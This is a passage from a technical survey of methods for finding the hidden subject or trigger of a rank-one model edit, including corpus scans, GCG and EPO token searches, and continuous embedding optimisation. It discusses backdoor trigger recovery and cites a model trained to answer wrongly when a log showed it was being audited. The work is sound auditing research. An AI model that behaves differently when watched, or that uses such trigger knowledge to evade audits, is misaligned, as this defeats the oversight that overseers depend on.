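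A mention can also produce less than the full activation, since the subject's key shifts with the wording. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports that edits in higher layers generalize much less well to rephrased prompts, so the problem may be worse there. If a rare subject is mentioned only once in the corpus, that mention might produce only a weak activation.

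Choosing relevant text helps more than scanning more text. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes scanning the whole training set of a model with small rank-one adapters. The adapters responded to a single recognisable kind of text about as often as ordinary units did. A ROME edit has no training set to scan, but an auditor who suspects the edit concerns a politician could scan news articles or parliamentary records.

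If the subject is absent from the corpus, adding more text improves the best match only slowly. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* took internal states from web pages and searched other web text for the closest match. With the mean state subtracted from both vectors, the best match in 10 million tokens had an average cosine of about 0.60, and each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025. At that rate, reaching 0.80 would take eight doublings, or about 2.6 billion tokens.

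An empty result is useful when checking for side effects. If no token in 100 million has a firing strength above 0.5, such tokens probably occur fewer than three times per 100 million in similar text. This estimate has 95 per cent confidence and again assumes that the tokens are scattered randomly.

### What tops the list instead

A scan always has a highest-scoring token, whether or not the subject is in the corpus. Keys with unusually large norms are a common cause of false hits, because v·k grows with the norm of k. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that the changes made by LoRA adapters sometimes spike on very early tokens, so the researchers analysed only the last 20 tokens of each passage. Tokens with large keys score high for many unrelated directions, so high scores for the control names in the same pass will reveal them.

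Names related to the subject can also score high, as Kobe Bryant did for Michael Jordan. The top ten trigger candidates for the Musk backdoor likewise included "tesla", "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett". This is weaker evidence because the backdoor's training data included prompts about other public figures.

The top hits often seem to share a theme even when they have nothing to do with the edit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated single units in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For unit 221, each of three corpora suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings had nothing in common. The top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described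 people pulling out documents or business cards.

Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single units and 82 per cent for random directions, but in 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. A shared pattern therefore doesn't show that a direction has a meaning. Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora.

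This happens partly because the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different neighbourhood in each corpus. Neighbouring sentences resemble each other, which gives the top ten a theme. A few outliers also appear repeatedly among the top hits. In the Quora data, the most unusual 1 per cent of sentences made up 48 per cent of all top hits, but the illusion remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them.

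Later studies found similar problems in newer models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B from sample texts, then scored the explanations. On one measure, the ten best-scoring features on the Pile overlapped less than chance would predict with the ten best on C4; both are general text collections. A new random sample from the same corpus could change the ranking just as much. The study ranked features by explanation scores rather than comparing top examples, and each corpus sample had only 320,000 tokens, so a large scan may be more stable.

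*From Input to Output* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a corpus can miss what activates a direction. One feature had 45 stored example texts, mostly showing the word "the". A scan of the whole vocabulary in short sentences found 22 tokens that activated the feature. Many expressed location in various languages, and none occurred in the stored examples.

Unlike these features, an edit has a definite subject. If that subject is common enough to appear in several corpora, its name should be among the top hits in each. If the top hits from Wikipedia, news and fiction have different themes, the subject is probably missing from all three. Scanning at least two corpora and the vocabulary is therefore an easy check.

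### Hits that share part of the name

As with a list, a compositional subject is no harder to find than any other if the corpus contains its full name. Otherwise, the best hits may contain only part of the name. For the "BadMagic" backdoor trained with LoRA, the vocabulary scan by Petrowitsch and colleagues returned "magic", "magique" and "bad" first. An auditor who sees only hits about magic could easily conclude that magic is the subject.

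*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* reports the closest test of a corpus scan on a rank-one change. The researchers trained rank-one adapters to respond to a trigger, then searched up to 10 million passages of 32 tokens for the best matches to each adapter's input direction. For triggers such as "Norway" or "violin", 49 per cent of the top 16 passages named the trigger, compared with only 5 per cent for three-digit codes such as 864.

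Rarity is an unlikely explanation, since 320 million tokens of web text must contain most three-digit numbers many times. The researchers used Qwen models, which usually read numbers one digit at a time, so each code is a combination of digits and the last digit alone does little to identify it. The context may also matter, because the adapters learned the codes in phrases like "authenticate with your SEP code 864", which ordinary web pages hardly ever contain.

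A reader may misidentify the trigger even when the high-activation passage contains it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that fires mainly on tokens following "cup of" or "drank", and doesn't fire on "coffee" alone. Someone who read only the highlighted tokens would miss that the preceding words matter.

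The searcher can find which words matter by replacing them one at a time and recomputing the firing strength. Suppose a hit ends in "Eiffel Tower". If replacing "Eiffel" with "Tokyo" or "Tower" with "Bridge" lowers the firing strength, but replacing other words in the sentence hardly changes it, the trigger is the full name. A 20-word passage takes about 20 short runs.

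## Searching token by token with gradients

Unlike a search through a list or corpus, which can only return names it contains, a gradient search can start from any text, even random tokens. It estimates which single-token change would raise the firing strength most, makes that change and repeats. This is a form of activation maximisation, the search for an input that maximises a chosen internal quantity. Activation maximisation has long worked for image models, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a token can only be replaced whole, so a text search needs a way to predict the effect of a complete swap.

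### Estimating the effect of a swap

A model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which it looks up in a table. The firing strength g is a smooth function of these embeddings, even though real text can use only the vectors in the table. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i, and e_w the embedding of a possible replacement w. The estimated change in g is:

`g(new text) − g(old text) ≈ (e_w − eᵢ) · ∇ᵢg`

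The gradient ∇ᵢg measures how fast g changes with each entry of eᵢ. A single backward pass gives the gradients at all positions, and multiplying them by the embedding table gives an estimate of how each possible token swap would affect g. A 12-token text in GPT-2 has about 603,000 such swaps. Testing them one by one at 10,000 a second would take about a minute.

As before, the searcher can use v·k in place of g, and should search in both directions if the sign is unknown.

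The backward pass starts at the key. In GPT-2, where k = σ(W_fc x), the gradient of d·k with respect to the block's input x is:

`W_fcᵀ (σ′(W_fc x) ⊙ d)`

Here σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The slope is almost zero for a unit with a large negative input, so if the subject's key depends on units that are inactive on the current text, those units contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Earlier tokens affect x only through attention, so a token that currently receives little attention also has a small gradient, even if a different token in its place would receive much more.

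Both problems arise because a gradient describes g only near the current text, whereas swapping a token jumps to a different embedding. The error normally grows with roughly the square of the distance, so doubling the distance doubles the predicted change but roughly quadruples the error. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that models handle badly, attributes the poor predictions of earlier methods to this distance. Those methods compensate by testing many candidates.

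The estimate also treats swaps at different positions as independent. If two swaps change the embeddings by δ₁ and δ₂, the estimate is δ₁·∇₁g + δ₂·∇₂g. The true change also includes a term δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, where H₁₂ describes how a change at one position alters the gradient at the other. This term could make up most of the change in g for a name whose tokens trigger the edit only in combination.

### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate search

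*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) derived this estimate for classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent. Keeping several of the best texts at each step of the search worked better than keeping only one.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the estimate to find prompts that draw facts out of language models. They used it only to shortlist 10 or 100 tokens for one position at a time, then ran the model on each and kept the one that worked best. The resulting prompts put the right answer first in 43.3 per cent of cases, compared with 34.1 per cent for the best earlier single prompts. The prompts didn't have to make sense. The best template for film reviews added "atmosphere alot dialogue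 Clone totally" after the review, and with it the model judged 91 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 85 per cent with a handwritten prompt.

The next version is greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that activates features in language models, describes one round as follows:

1. Compute the gradients for the current text.
2. Make a shortlist of replacement tokens with the best estimates.
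3. Build a batch of new texts, each with one token replaced at a random position.
4. Run the model on the whole batch and keep the best text.

AutoPrompt picks a position before it chooses a token, whereas GCG compares swaps at all positions in the same round. Maloyan and colleagues call GCG's approach a seemingly minor change that substantially improves results with the same amount of computation.

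For a short name and a small model, the searcher can skip the gradient estimate and test every single-token swap. A three-token name in GPT-2 has 150,771 possible swaps, and testing them all takes 15 seconds. Shortlisting 512 tokens for each position cuts the time to 0.15 seconds but may leave out the right token. Testing every swap avoids the estimate's error but still changes only one token at a time. Gradients save more time when the text is long, the model is large, or the search has to restart many times.

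### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG tends to produce gibberish because nothing in its objective favours natural text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also rewards fluency. For a text t of n tokens whose last token has the key kₙ, their objective applied to a key direction is:

`L_λ(t) = (d·kₙ) / (d·k*) + (λ/n) Σ log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁ … tᵢ)`

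The first term is the firing strength. The second is minus λ times the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability a language model assigns to each next token. A larger λ therefore pushes the search toward more natural text.

The right λ depends on the target and on how much oddness a reader will tolerate, so EPO searches with several values at once. Thompson and colleagues used eight, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. The search goes through these steps:

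1. **Start.** Create a population of eight texts, each made of 12 random tokens.
2. **Shortlist.** Compute the gradient of the objective for each text, and list the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. **Mutate.** Make 32 copies of each text and replace one token in each copy with a token from the shortlist for its position. This gives 256 new texts.
4. **Select.** Score them all exactly, and keep the best one for each of the eight values of λ. The same text can win more than one place. Forcing the winners to be different worked substantially worse.
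5. **Restart.** Every 30 rounds, pick a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keep only the best text for that value and rebuild the population from it. This helps the search leave a dead end. Within ten rounds, the new population is typically better than the old one at every level of fluency.

A run of 300 rounds tests 76,800 texts, or about 920,000 tokens. The run returns a range of texts, from natural ones that activate the target weakly to gibberish that activates it strongly. With one text and λ = 0, EPO reduces to GCG.

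These settings assume a target with about the same numerical range as the cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues warn that other targets need rescaling, and firing strength is one of these. Suppose natural text has a cross-entropy of 4 and gibberish 10. A gibberish text with g = 1 then beats a natural text with g = 0 only if λ is below 1/6, which is true of one of the eight values. Multiplying g by ten raises this limit to about 1.7, and the gibberish text then wins at five of the eight.

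An auditor can instead use the cosine between kₙ and k* as the target. Computing either target requires only the layers up to the edited one, but the fluency term requires a complete language model, which can be a different model if it uses the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues got more understandable texts when they used a larger model to score fluency.

### How EPO compares with scanning text

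Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. They looked for text that put the model's internal state as far as possible along each direction, and compared EPO with trying 1,024 random token sequences and with scanning 100 million tokens from the Pile.

Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO achieved the highest values. To compare natural texts, Thompson and colleagues accepted only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6. This is about two standard deviations above the average for ordinary 12-token passages from the Pile, which have a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Under this limit, the scan and EPO had similar results, with the scan slightly ahead, and both did far better than random sequences.

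This is encouraging for directions in general, but any text that points far enough along a random direction counts as a success. An edit has a specific subject, and its peak may be much sharper. Thompson and colleagues illustrate EPO's reach with a value 7.5 standard deviations above the average for random prompts. By the earlier estimate for GPT-2 XL, a token that receives the full edit is at about 80 times the usual level. The two scales aren't identical, but a search that reached ten times the usual level would look successful at only an eighth of the strength needed for the full edit.

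For two single units in the same model, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's texts with the 64 strongest examples from a scan of 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO reached activations higher by 1 to 1.5. One of the units, in layer 10, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". For this unit, EPO also found the misspelling "exmaple", which is too rare to turn up in a small scan, and combinations such as "ie for example", which activated the unit more strongly than an ordinary phrase. The misspelling suggests that a search could find a rare name that triggers a rank-one edit, but the combinations are a warning that it may also join fragments of several names into a text that nobody would write.

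Results also vary widely from run to run. Over 60 runs on this unit with different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but lower ones did so less reliably, so the worst run alone would not have shown what the unit responds to.

One run takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics card, so 60 runs take about 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only one run in 20 reaches the subject, 60 runs have a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. This is practical for a single edit. For a thousand edits, even one run each would take over two days, whereas a corpus scan can score all thousand directions in one pass.

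### Getting help from other language models

EPO changes one token at a time, but a better text may differ in several places. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tried to address this by having other language models rewrite the texts during the search. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current population every 50 rounds and proposes new sentences that follow the same patterns. In EPO-Inpainting, every 15 rounds, the search freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the target most, along with some others chosen at random, and a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text rewrites the rest.

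The benchmark includes 205 features from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal state into many directions, each ideally with one meaning. The table covers 102 of these features and includes only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Activations are scaled so that 1 is the highest recorded for corpus text.

| Method | Average activation | Share of features on which it beat EPO |
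|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 3% |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | 4% |

The rewriting helps modestly, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the three EPO averages overlap. EPO's large lead over the corpus examples doesn't contradict the test on random directions, because an upper limit of 9 allows much stranger text than a limit of 6, and the comparison used a stored set of top examples instead of a new scan.

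The searches also corrected misleading descriptions. One feature mostly fires on the number "1", which wasn't in its published description. GPT-4o relied on that description and wrote the wrong kind of text, whereas EPO found inputs that activated the feature strongly. For another feature, the stored examples were mainly about recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. An auditor whose corpus scan has found something similar to an edit's subject might use this approach to search for related text that triggers the edit.

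To find text that triggers an edit, the searcher should maximise the highest score at any token, or the score at the last token, rather than the average over the text. Graham and colleagues found that the average was a worse target even for these features, and an edit to one name needs to fire only at the end of that name.

### Why optimised texts look strange

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined what such texts consist of. They took natural prompts and used GCG to find other prompts that made the model continue in nearly the same way. For one small model, the counterpart of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles".

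The optimised prompts depended more on tokens that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may learn less about these tokens, so the tokens could have a stronger signal during the search. This tendency could be stronger for a rank-one edit, because C⁻¹ gives more weight to unusual directions and rare tokens may well have unusual keys. If so, a strange token in the result is weak evidence that the edited name contains it.

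Melamed and colleagues also removed tokens one at a time and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. One token, often a punctuation mark at the end, usually had far more influence than the rest. They concluded that optimised prompts are mostly filler. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) seems to conflict with this conclusion, because it found that replacing a token with an "unknown" marker generally changed the model's behaviour more in optimised prompts than in natural ones, even when the token looked meaningless.

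Both can be true, because one token can dominate a prompt even if every other token also matters more than it would in a natural sentence. So an auditor shouldn't discard the parts of a result that look like nonsense. Replacing the tokens one at a time, as with a corpus hit, will show which ones matter.

Sparse classifiers could also tell optimised prompts from natural ones using only a few of the model's internal activations. A text found by optimisation can therefore have nearly the same effect as a natural one even though the model represents the two differently, so an auditor should check the cosine with k* as well as the firing strength.

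### Recovering triggers that someone planted

The best tests of whether a gradient search can find a specific text come from backdoors, because the researchers know the right answer. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning team found working triggers but not the secret ones. The full results make the failure look more general:

| Method | Match with the secret triggers | Success at producing the output |
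|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| Three baseline methods | 0.105–0.131 | 0.030–0.056 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

One version of the algorithm almost never produced the right output, while another almost always did, so the details of a search matter a great deal. But the text found by the better version hardly matched the secret triggers any more closely. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that random sentences score above zero because they share a few words with the triggers by chance. A score of 0.167 may therefore reflect no real recovery. The paper also suggests, but does not test, that the gap between producing the output and finding the trigger grows with model size.

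One team found that the search converged much faster when it started from a trigger for a different output, even an unrelated one. The team kept pools of working triggers to start from. Someone searching for a rank-one edit's trigger could similarly start from real names instead of random tokens. The gain might be smaller, because one fine-tuning run had planted all the triggers in the challenge, whereas a ROME edit contains only one subject.

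The same team proposed measuring how tightly a trigger fits by starting at the correct trigger and checking how much small changes can improve on it. A researcher who made an edit can do this by testing every single-token swap in the subject's name, which takes seconds. If some swaps raise g well above its value for the name, a search for the highest g will probably move away from the name even if it reaches it.

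In a more controlled test, Graham and colleagues trained three models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. EPO recovered the one-token trigger in 5.1 per cent of cases and GCG in 2.5 per cent. Neither ever recovered the longer triggers.

Both searches tried to make the wrong answers more likely, but texts other than the trigger can also do that. Some of EPO's texts just contained a different question. An edit's key direction is a more direct target, and another experiment by Graham and colleagues suggests that this can make a large difference. One of their models gave wrong answers when a system log indicated that it was being audited. EPO never found a text resembling these logs when its target was the wrong answers. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a single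 direction that detects the trigger inside the model, and used it as the target instead. The new texts were much closer to the real logs and produced the wrong answers nearly 100 per cent of the time.

Training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. ROME writes the direction into the weights, so the auditor can get it without examples. This is the strongest reason to expect a search on an edit to do better than the challenge entries. But many different logs could trigger that model, while an edit may respond to only one name. The experiment shows that an internal direction can guide a search to the right kind of text, but it doesn't show that the direction can guide a search to an exact string.

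### Names that span several tokens

Thompson and colleagues report that EPO often gets stuck when an important word consists of two tokens. Changing either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may not increase the target's activation, although changing both could improve fluency and activation.

Suppose the edited subject is "Libertarian", split into "Libert" and "arian", and the current text ends in "green party". The numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns give ten times the firing strength minus λ times the cross-entropy.

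| Last two tokens | Firing strength | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green + party | 0.02 | 4.0 | −3.8 | −0.20 |
| Libert + party | 0.03 | 4.6 | −4.3 | −0.16 |
| green + arian | 0.10 | 4.9 | −3.9 | 0.51 |
| Libert + arian | 1.00 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 9.59 |

With λ = 1, both single swaps lower the score, so the search stays at "green party". With λ = 0.1, it can move to "green arian" and then replace "green". This is one advantage of EPO's population, in which texts scored with a low λ can make less fluent swaps that a higher λ would rule out. But it works only if part of the name, here "arian", noticeably raises the firing strength by itself.

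Testing pairs of tokens is a more direct solution. Taking the 512 best candidates at each of two neighbouring positions gives 262,144 pairs, which take about 26 seconds to test, compared with 70 hours for all pairs in GPT-2's vocabulary. But both correct tokens must be among these candidates, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 10,000 if the gradient carried no information about the name. Thompson and colleagues suggest allowing the search to insert and delete tokens, or averaging the gradient over several similar texts. The average might reveal a useful token that has little effect in the current text.

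Proposing complete names avoids the problem. A language model could read the best texts so far and suggest people, places or companies that fit them, much as GPT-4o suggests sentences in EPO-Assist. The searcher would then test each name as if it came from a list. This approach depends on the language model being able to produce the right name, so it would help more with "University of Washington" than with an obscure private person.

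It doesn't matter if a rare subject's name is missing from a corpus, because the vocabulary contains all its tokens. The difficulty is keeping the text fluent enough. If four tokens of a 12-token text belong to an unfamiliar name and each has a surprise of 10, while the other eight average 3.7, the cross-entropy is 5.8. This is just under the limit of 6, so a slightly longer or stranger name would exceed it. A searcher who suspects a rare name should give more weight to the low-λ texts and not dismiss them as gibberish.

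The search can also return a token sequence that no written text produces. When someone types the result, the tokenizer may join two of the tokens into one, which changes the key. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) avoids this by allowing only sequences that stay the same after conversion to text and back. The same rule would help here, since the searcher wants a trigger that people can type.

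### No direct test on an edit yet

Apparently no one has published a gradient search on the key direction of a ROME edit. Sun and colleagues leave such a search to future work and say it could pose a greater risk than their own attack.

The closest experiment on edited models is in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, which uses GCG to find a prefix that counteracts edits by making the model prefer its original answers. The search optimises one prefix over many edited facts, and each training example already includes the subject, the relation and both answers. A trigger search, by contrast, has to find an unknown subject.

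A direct test would take fairly little work, because ROME edits are quick to make and the researcher knows the correct name. The researcher should edit subjects of one, two, three and four tokens, including some rare ones, and give each search the same number of restarts. For each search, they should record the firing strength, the cosine with k* and how many tokens of the name it found. Running the exact single-token search on the same edits would distinguish failures caused by errors in the gradient estimate from cases where no single swap helps. If the exact search also gets stuck, better gradients alone won't solve the problem.

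## Optimising a continuous input and rounding it to tokens

Because the model works with embeddings, a gradient search can adjust those vectors directly in small steps and look up the nearest real tokens at the end. The optimisation is usually easy and can reach far higher scores than any text. Rounding causes problems because the best vectors are seldom close to those of real tokens.

### From pixels to tokens

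Unlike ordinary training, which changes the weights, activation maximisation in image models keeps them fixed and uses gradient ascent to change the input (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025). Starting from random noise, researchers have produced pictures of stripes or textures that show what single units detect.

This works because every intermediate step is still an image. Text has no such steps. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that there are no words between "green" and "red". In GPT-2 XL, only 50,257 points in the 1,600-dimensional embedding space belong to tokens.

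### Three versions of the search

The simplest version treats the embedding at each position as a free vector and repeatedly moves it uphill, with step size η:

`eᵢ ← eᵢ + η ∇ᵢg`

At the end, the searcher replaces each eᵢ with the token whose embedding is closest.

A softened choice keeps the input among mixtures of real tokens. Each position holds a set of positive weights over the whole vocabulary that add up to one, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

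`eᵢ = Σ pᵢ(w) e_w`, where `pᵢ = softmax(zᵢ / τ)`

The search adjusts the scores zᵢ. A high temperature τ spreads the weight over many tokens, and a low one concentrates it on a single token. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise, so that the top token at each step is a random draw from the current weights. It lowers τ slowly so the search can explore mixtures before settling on one token per position.

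Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, round during the search as well as after it. At each step, they find the nearest tokens e′ to the current vectors e, compute the gradient at e′, and apply it to e:

`eᵢ ← eᵢ + η ∇ᵢg(e′)`

The gradient is therefore always computed on a real text, while the continuous vectors accumulate small updates until one vector rounds to a different token. A method that keeps only the rounded vectors can stall, because a small step away from a token rounds back to the same token.

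Rounding still reduces accuracy. On a task of judging whether a text is positive, GPT-2 Large had an accuracy of 80.8 per cent without a learned prompt, 88.1 per cent with one from this method, and 93.4 per cent with unrounded vectors. The rounded prompt kept a little over half of the gain from the unrounded vectors.

### How a high score disappears

As an invented example, suppose embeddings have two entries and a unit's activation is max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 2). Gradient ascent raises both entries equally and stops at (3, 3).

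| Input vector | Activation | Distance from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the optimised vector | 4 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.8), "tower" | 0 | 3.04 |
| (2.6, −0.1), "mast" | 0.5 | 3.13 |

Rounding returns "tower", which doesn't activate the unit. "Mast" does activate it, but is slightly further from the optimised input. Both tokens score far below that input.

Real models behave much like this. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised a one-word input for each of 924 units in BERT. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word. Their average cosine with the nearest word was 0.12, less than the cosine between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7 per cent of the units, the nearest word wasn't the word that activated the unit most.

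The optimised vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as real embeddings, so their length doesn't explain the gap. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that free vectors in other models could grow longer than real embeddings and round to the wrong tokens as a result. They added a penalty to keep the vectors similar to real embeddings.

### Early attempts on language models

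*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) compared several of these methods on a small, pre-transformer model of image captions. After rounding, free vectors and a plain softmax did worse than a search through existing captions, but Gumbel-softmax did better. For a unit that helps to predict "race", the best caption fragment was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimised text "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" reached 13.32 and showed that the unit also responds to motorbike racing.

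The success didn't carry over to BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each Gumbel-softmax search from one of the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activation, but couldn't reliably match that starting activation. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence.

The softened choice can fail because a token that would work well by itself can contribute little to a mixture. In one failed run, the best word for the position was "hands", but the mixture gave it very little weight. As the temperature fell, the search dropped "hands" and was left with the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the unit strongly. In another case, "for" activated a unit strongly but its nearest neighbours hardly did, so the gradient did not point towards it.

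Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they saved an entire layer's activations for a known sentence and searched for an input that reproduced them. Later work confirms that success depends heavily on how much information the target contains.

### Recovering text from complete states

Słowikowski and Majewski recover a prompt from GPT-2 Small's final hidden states, one position at a time. They optimise a free vector until the model reproduces the state at that position, then test the nearest tokens in order and keep the first one that matches. The results for ten-token passages of web text depend heavily on how many tokens they test:

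| Steps per token | Most tokens tested | Prompts recovered exactly | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35% | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% | 15 seconds |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 28 seconds |

The last setting may test a fifth of the vocabulary at each position, so the optimisation narrows the choice but doesn't always identify the token. For tokens that the method got wrong, extra steps didn't bring the vector closer to the right token, and only a longer list of candidates helped. SipIt, which rounds at every step and stops at the first match, took 0.65 seconds per token.

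The problem gets harder with depth. Dong and colleagues optimised all positions of a prompt at once in Llama 2. When each embedding could be any vector, they recovered 53 per cent of prompts exactly from layer 2 but 6 per cent from layer 8, where the gradients became enormous. They then expressed each embedding as a combination of 4,096 basis vectors with bounded weights, and recovered 48 per cent from layer 8 and 27 per cent from layer 24 of 32. ROME edits a middle layer, so a search for its trigger text will probably have similar trouble with gradients.

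All these experiments had a target at every position, whereas an edit provides one only at the last token of the name. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the searcher's situation because it recovers an input from the scores that the model gives to every possible next token, which depend only on the final state at the last position. Its method, SODA, uses a softened choice with a low temperature, pulls the weights back towards zero at every step, and restarts regularly.

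In GPT-2 XL, SODA exactly recovered 99.7 per cent of random three-token inputs, 92 per cent of five-token inputs, 33 per cent of seven-token inputs and 0.3 per cent of ten-token inputs. So a single rich target at the last token can be enough to recover a short text. The searcher must supply the length, but can try several.

Success depends on the details of the method. On a smaller model, SODA recovered 80 per cent of inputs up to ten tokens long, but only 20 per cent without the pull towards zero. A plain search over free vectors recovered 25 per cent. Dong and colleagues tried a softmax over the vocabulary on longer prompts in Llama 2 and recovered nothing, even from layer 2.

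### One direction instead of a complete state

Skapars and colleagues also measured how recovery declines as the target shrinks. These figures are for random inputs of one to three tokens in a small model that writes children's stories:

| What the searcher knows about the next token | Inputs recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| All 50,257 scores | 99.9% |
| The 100 highest scores | 92% |
| The 10 highest scores | 35% |
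| The highest score | 1.6% |
| Only which token the model chose | 0.7% |

Continuous methods generally beat token swaps when they had all the scores, but most fell behind when they had only the output text.

A search for high g targets a single number, so it resembles the cases at the bottom of this table, while a search for a high cosine with k* is closer to those at the top. A searcher who can estimate C should therefore aim at k*. The match won't be as close as in these experiments, because k* is an average over several texts. Placing several random prefixes before the optimised tokens and averaging their keys would imitate how ROME computed k*. Nobody seems to have tried this on an edit.

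Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, compares complete and partial targets more directly. Akar built a steering vector that makes a model answer in German, recorded the hidden states it produced at four layers, and searched for a 20-token suffix that would produce the same states without it. The table gives the share of 30 English prompts that the model then answered in German, for two strengths of the steering vector:

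| Search | Gemma-2-2B, strength 1 | Gemma-2-2B, strength 2 | Qwen3-1.7B, strength 1 | Qwen3-1.7B, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free vectors | 97% | 93% | 93% | 70% |
| Token swaps | 53% | 87% | 80% | 97% |

At strength 1, free vectors clearly worked better. (At strength 2, they often made Qwen return nothing.) But when Akar replaced each free vector with its nearest token, the suffix produced no German answers.

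Akar also ran the token search on Gemma with a target that specified only how far the hidden states should point along the steering vector. Success fell from 87 per cent to 53 per cent, or to 40 per cent when the target covered a single position. This supports using a complete target, although the test covered only one model and 30 prompts. Its goal, an answer in German, is also much easier to achieve than a particular name.

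Optimising an input for a single number can still recover a word if that number combines enough units. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues picked the units that the word activated most strongly relative to each unit's maximum, and optimised an input for their average activation. Rounding never returned the original word when they used ten units, but it did for 67 per cent of the words when they used 250. A key direction also combines many units, according to one subject's key, so it should behave more like these groups than like a single unit. But the test covered only single-token inputs, and the groups had no equivalent of C⁻¹, which could lead the search to stranger vectors.

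### Rare and compositional subjects

Słowikowski and Majewski found that most errors fell on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, because these lie close together in the embedding space. Names and technical terms are farther from their neighbours, and the method recovered them more reliably. The available evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that a rare name will round to a more common neighbour.

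That advantage depends on the optimised vector coming close to the right token. SODA recovered 96 per cent of inputs that resembled the small model's training data but only 80 per cent of random token sequences, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs are harder to get close to. With only one direction as a target, the vector may end up far from every token. The nearest words for Baeumel and colleagues' single units included "triassic", "fuscous" and "cerambycidae", a family of beetles. An obscure word in the result is therefore poor evidence that the subject is obscure.

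When a subject is identified by a combination of tokens, rounding each position separately can produce the wrong combination. Suppose a continuous search for a basketball player ends with 55 per cent "Kobe" and 45 per cent "Michael" at one position, and 55 per cent "Jordan" and 45 per cent "Bryant" at the next. Rounding gives "Kobe Jordan", although both real names were in the mixture. Testing all four combinations would avoid this. For longer names, the searcher could fix the last token first, optimise the remaining positions again, and repeat for several candidate endings.

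A freely optimised vector can also replace several tokens. The early layers normally combine a name's tokens into one representation, but a vector optimised at the last position may approximate that representation directly. No token corresponds to such a vector, and rounding it can't recover the missing tokens. This follows from how keys form, but no experiment has tested it on an edited name.

### What the unrounded vectors can tell the searcher

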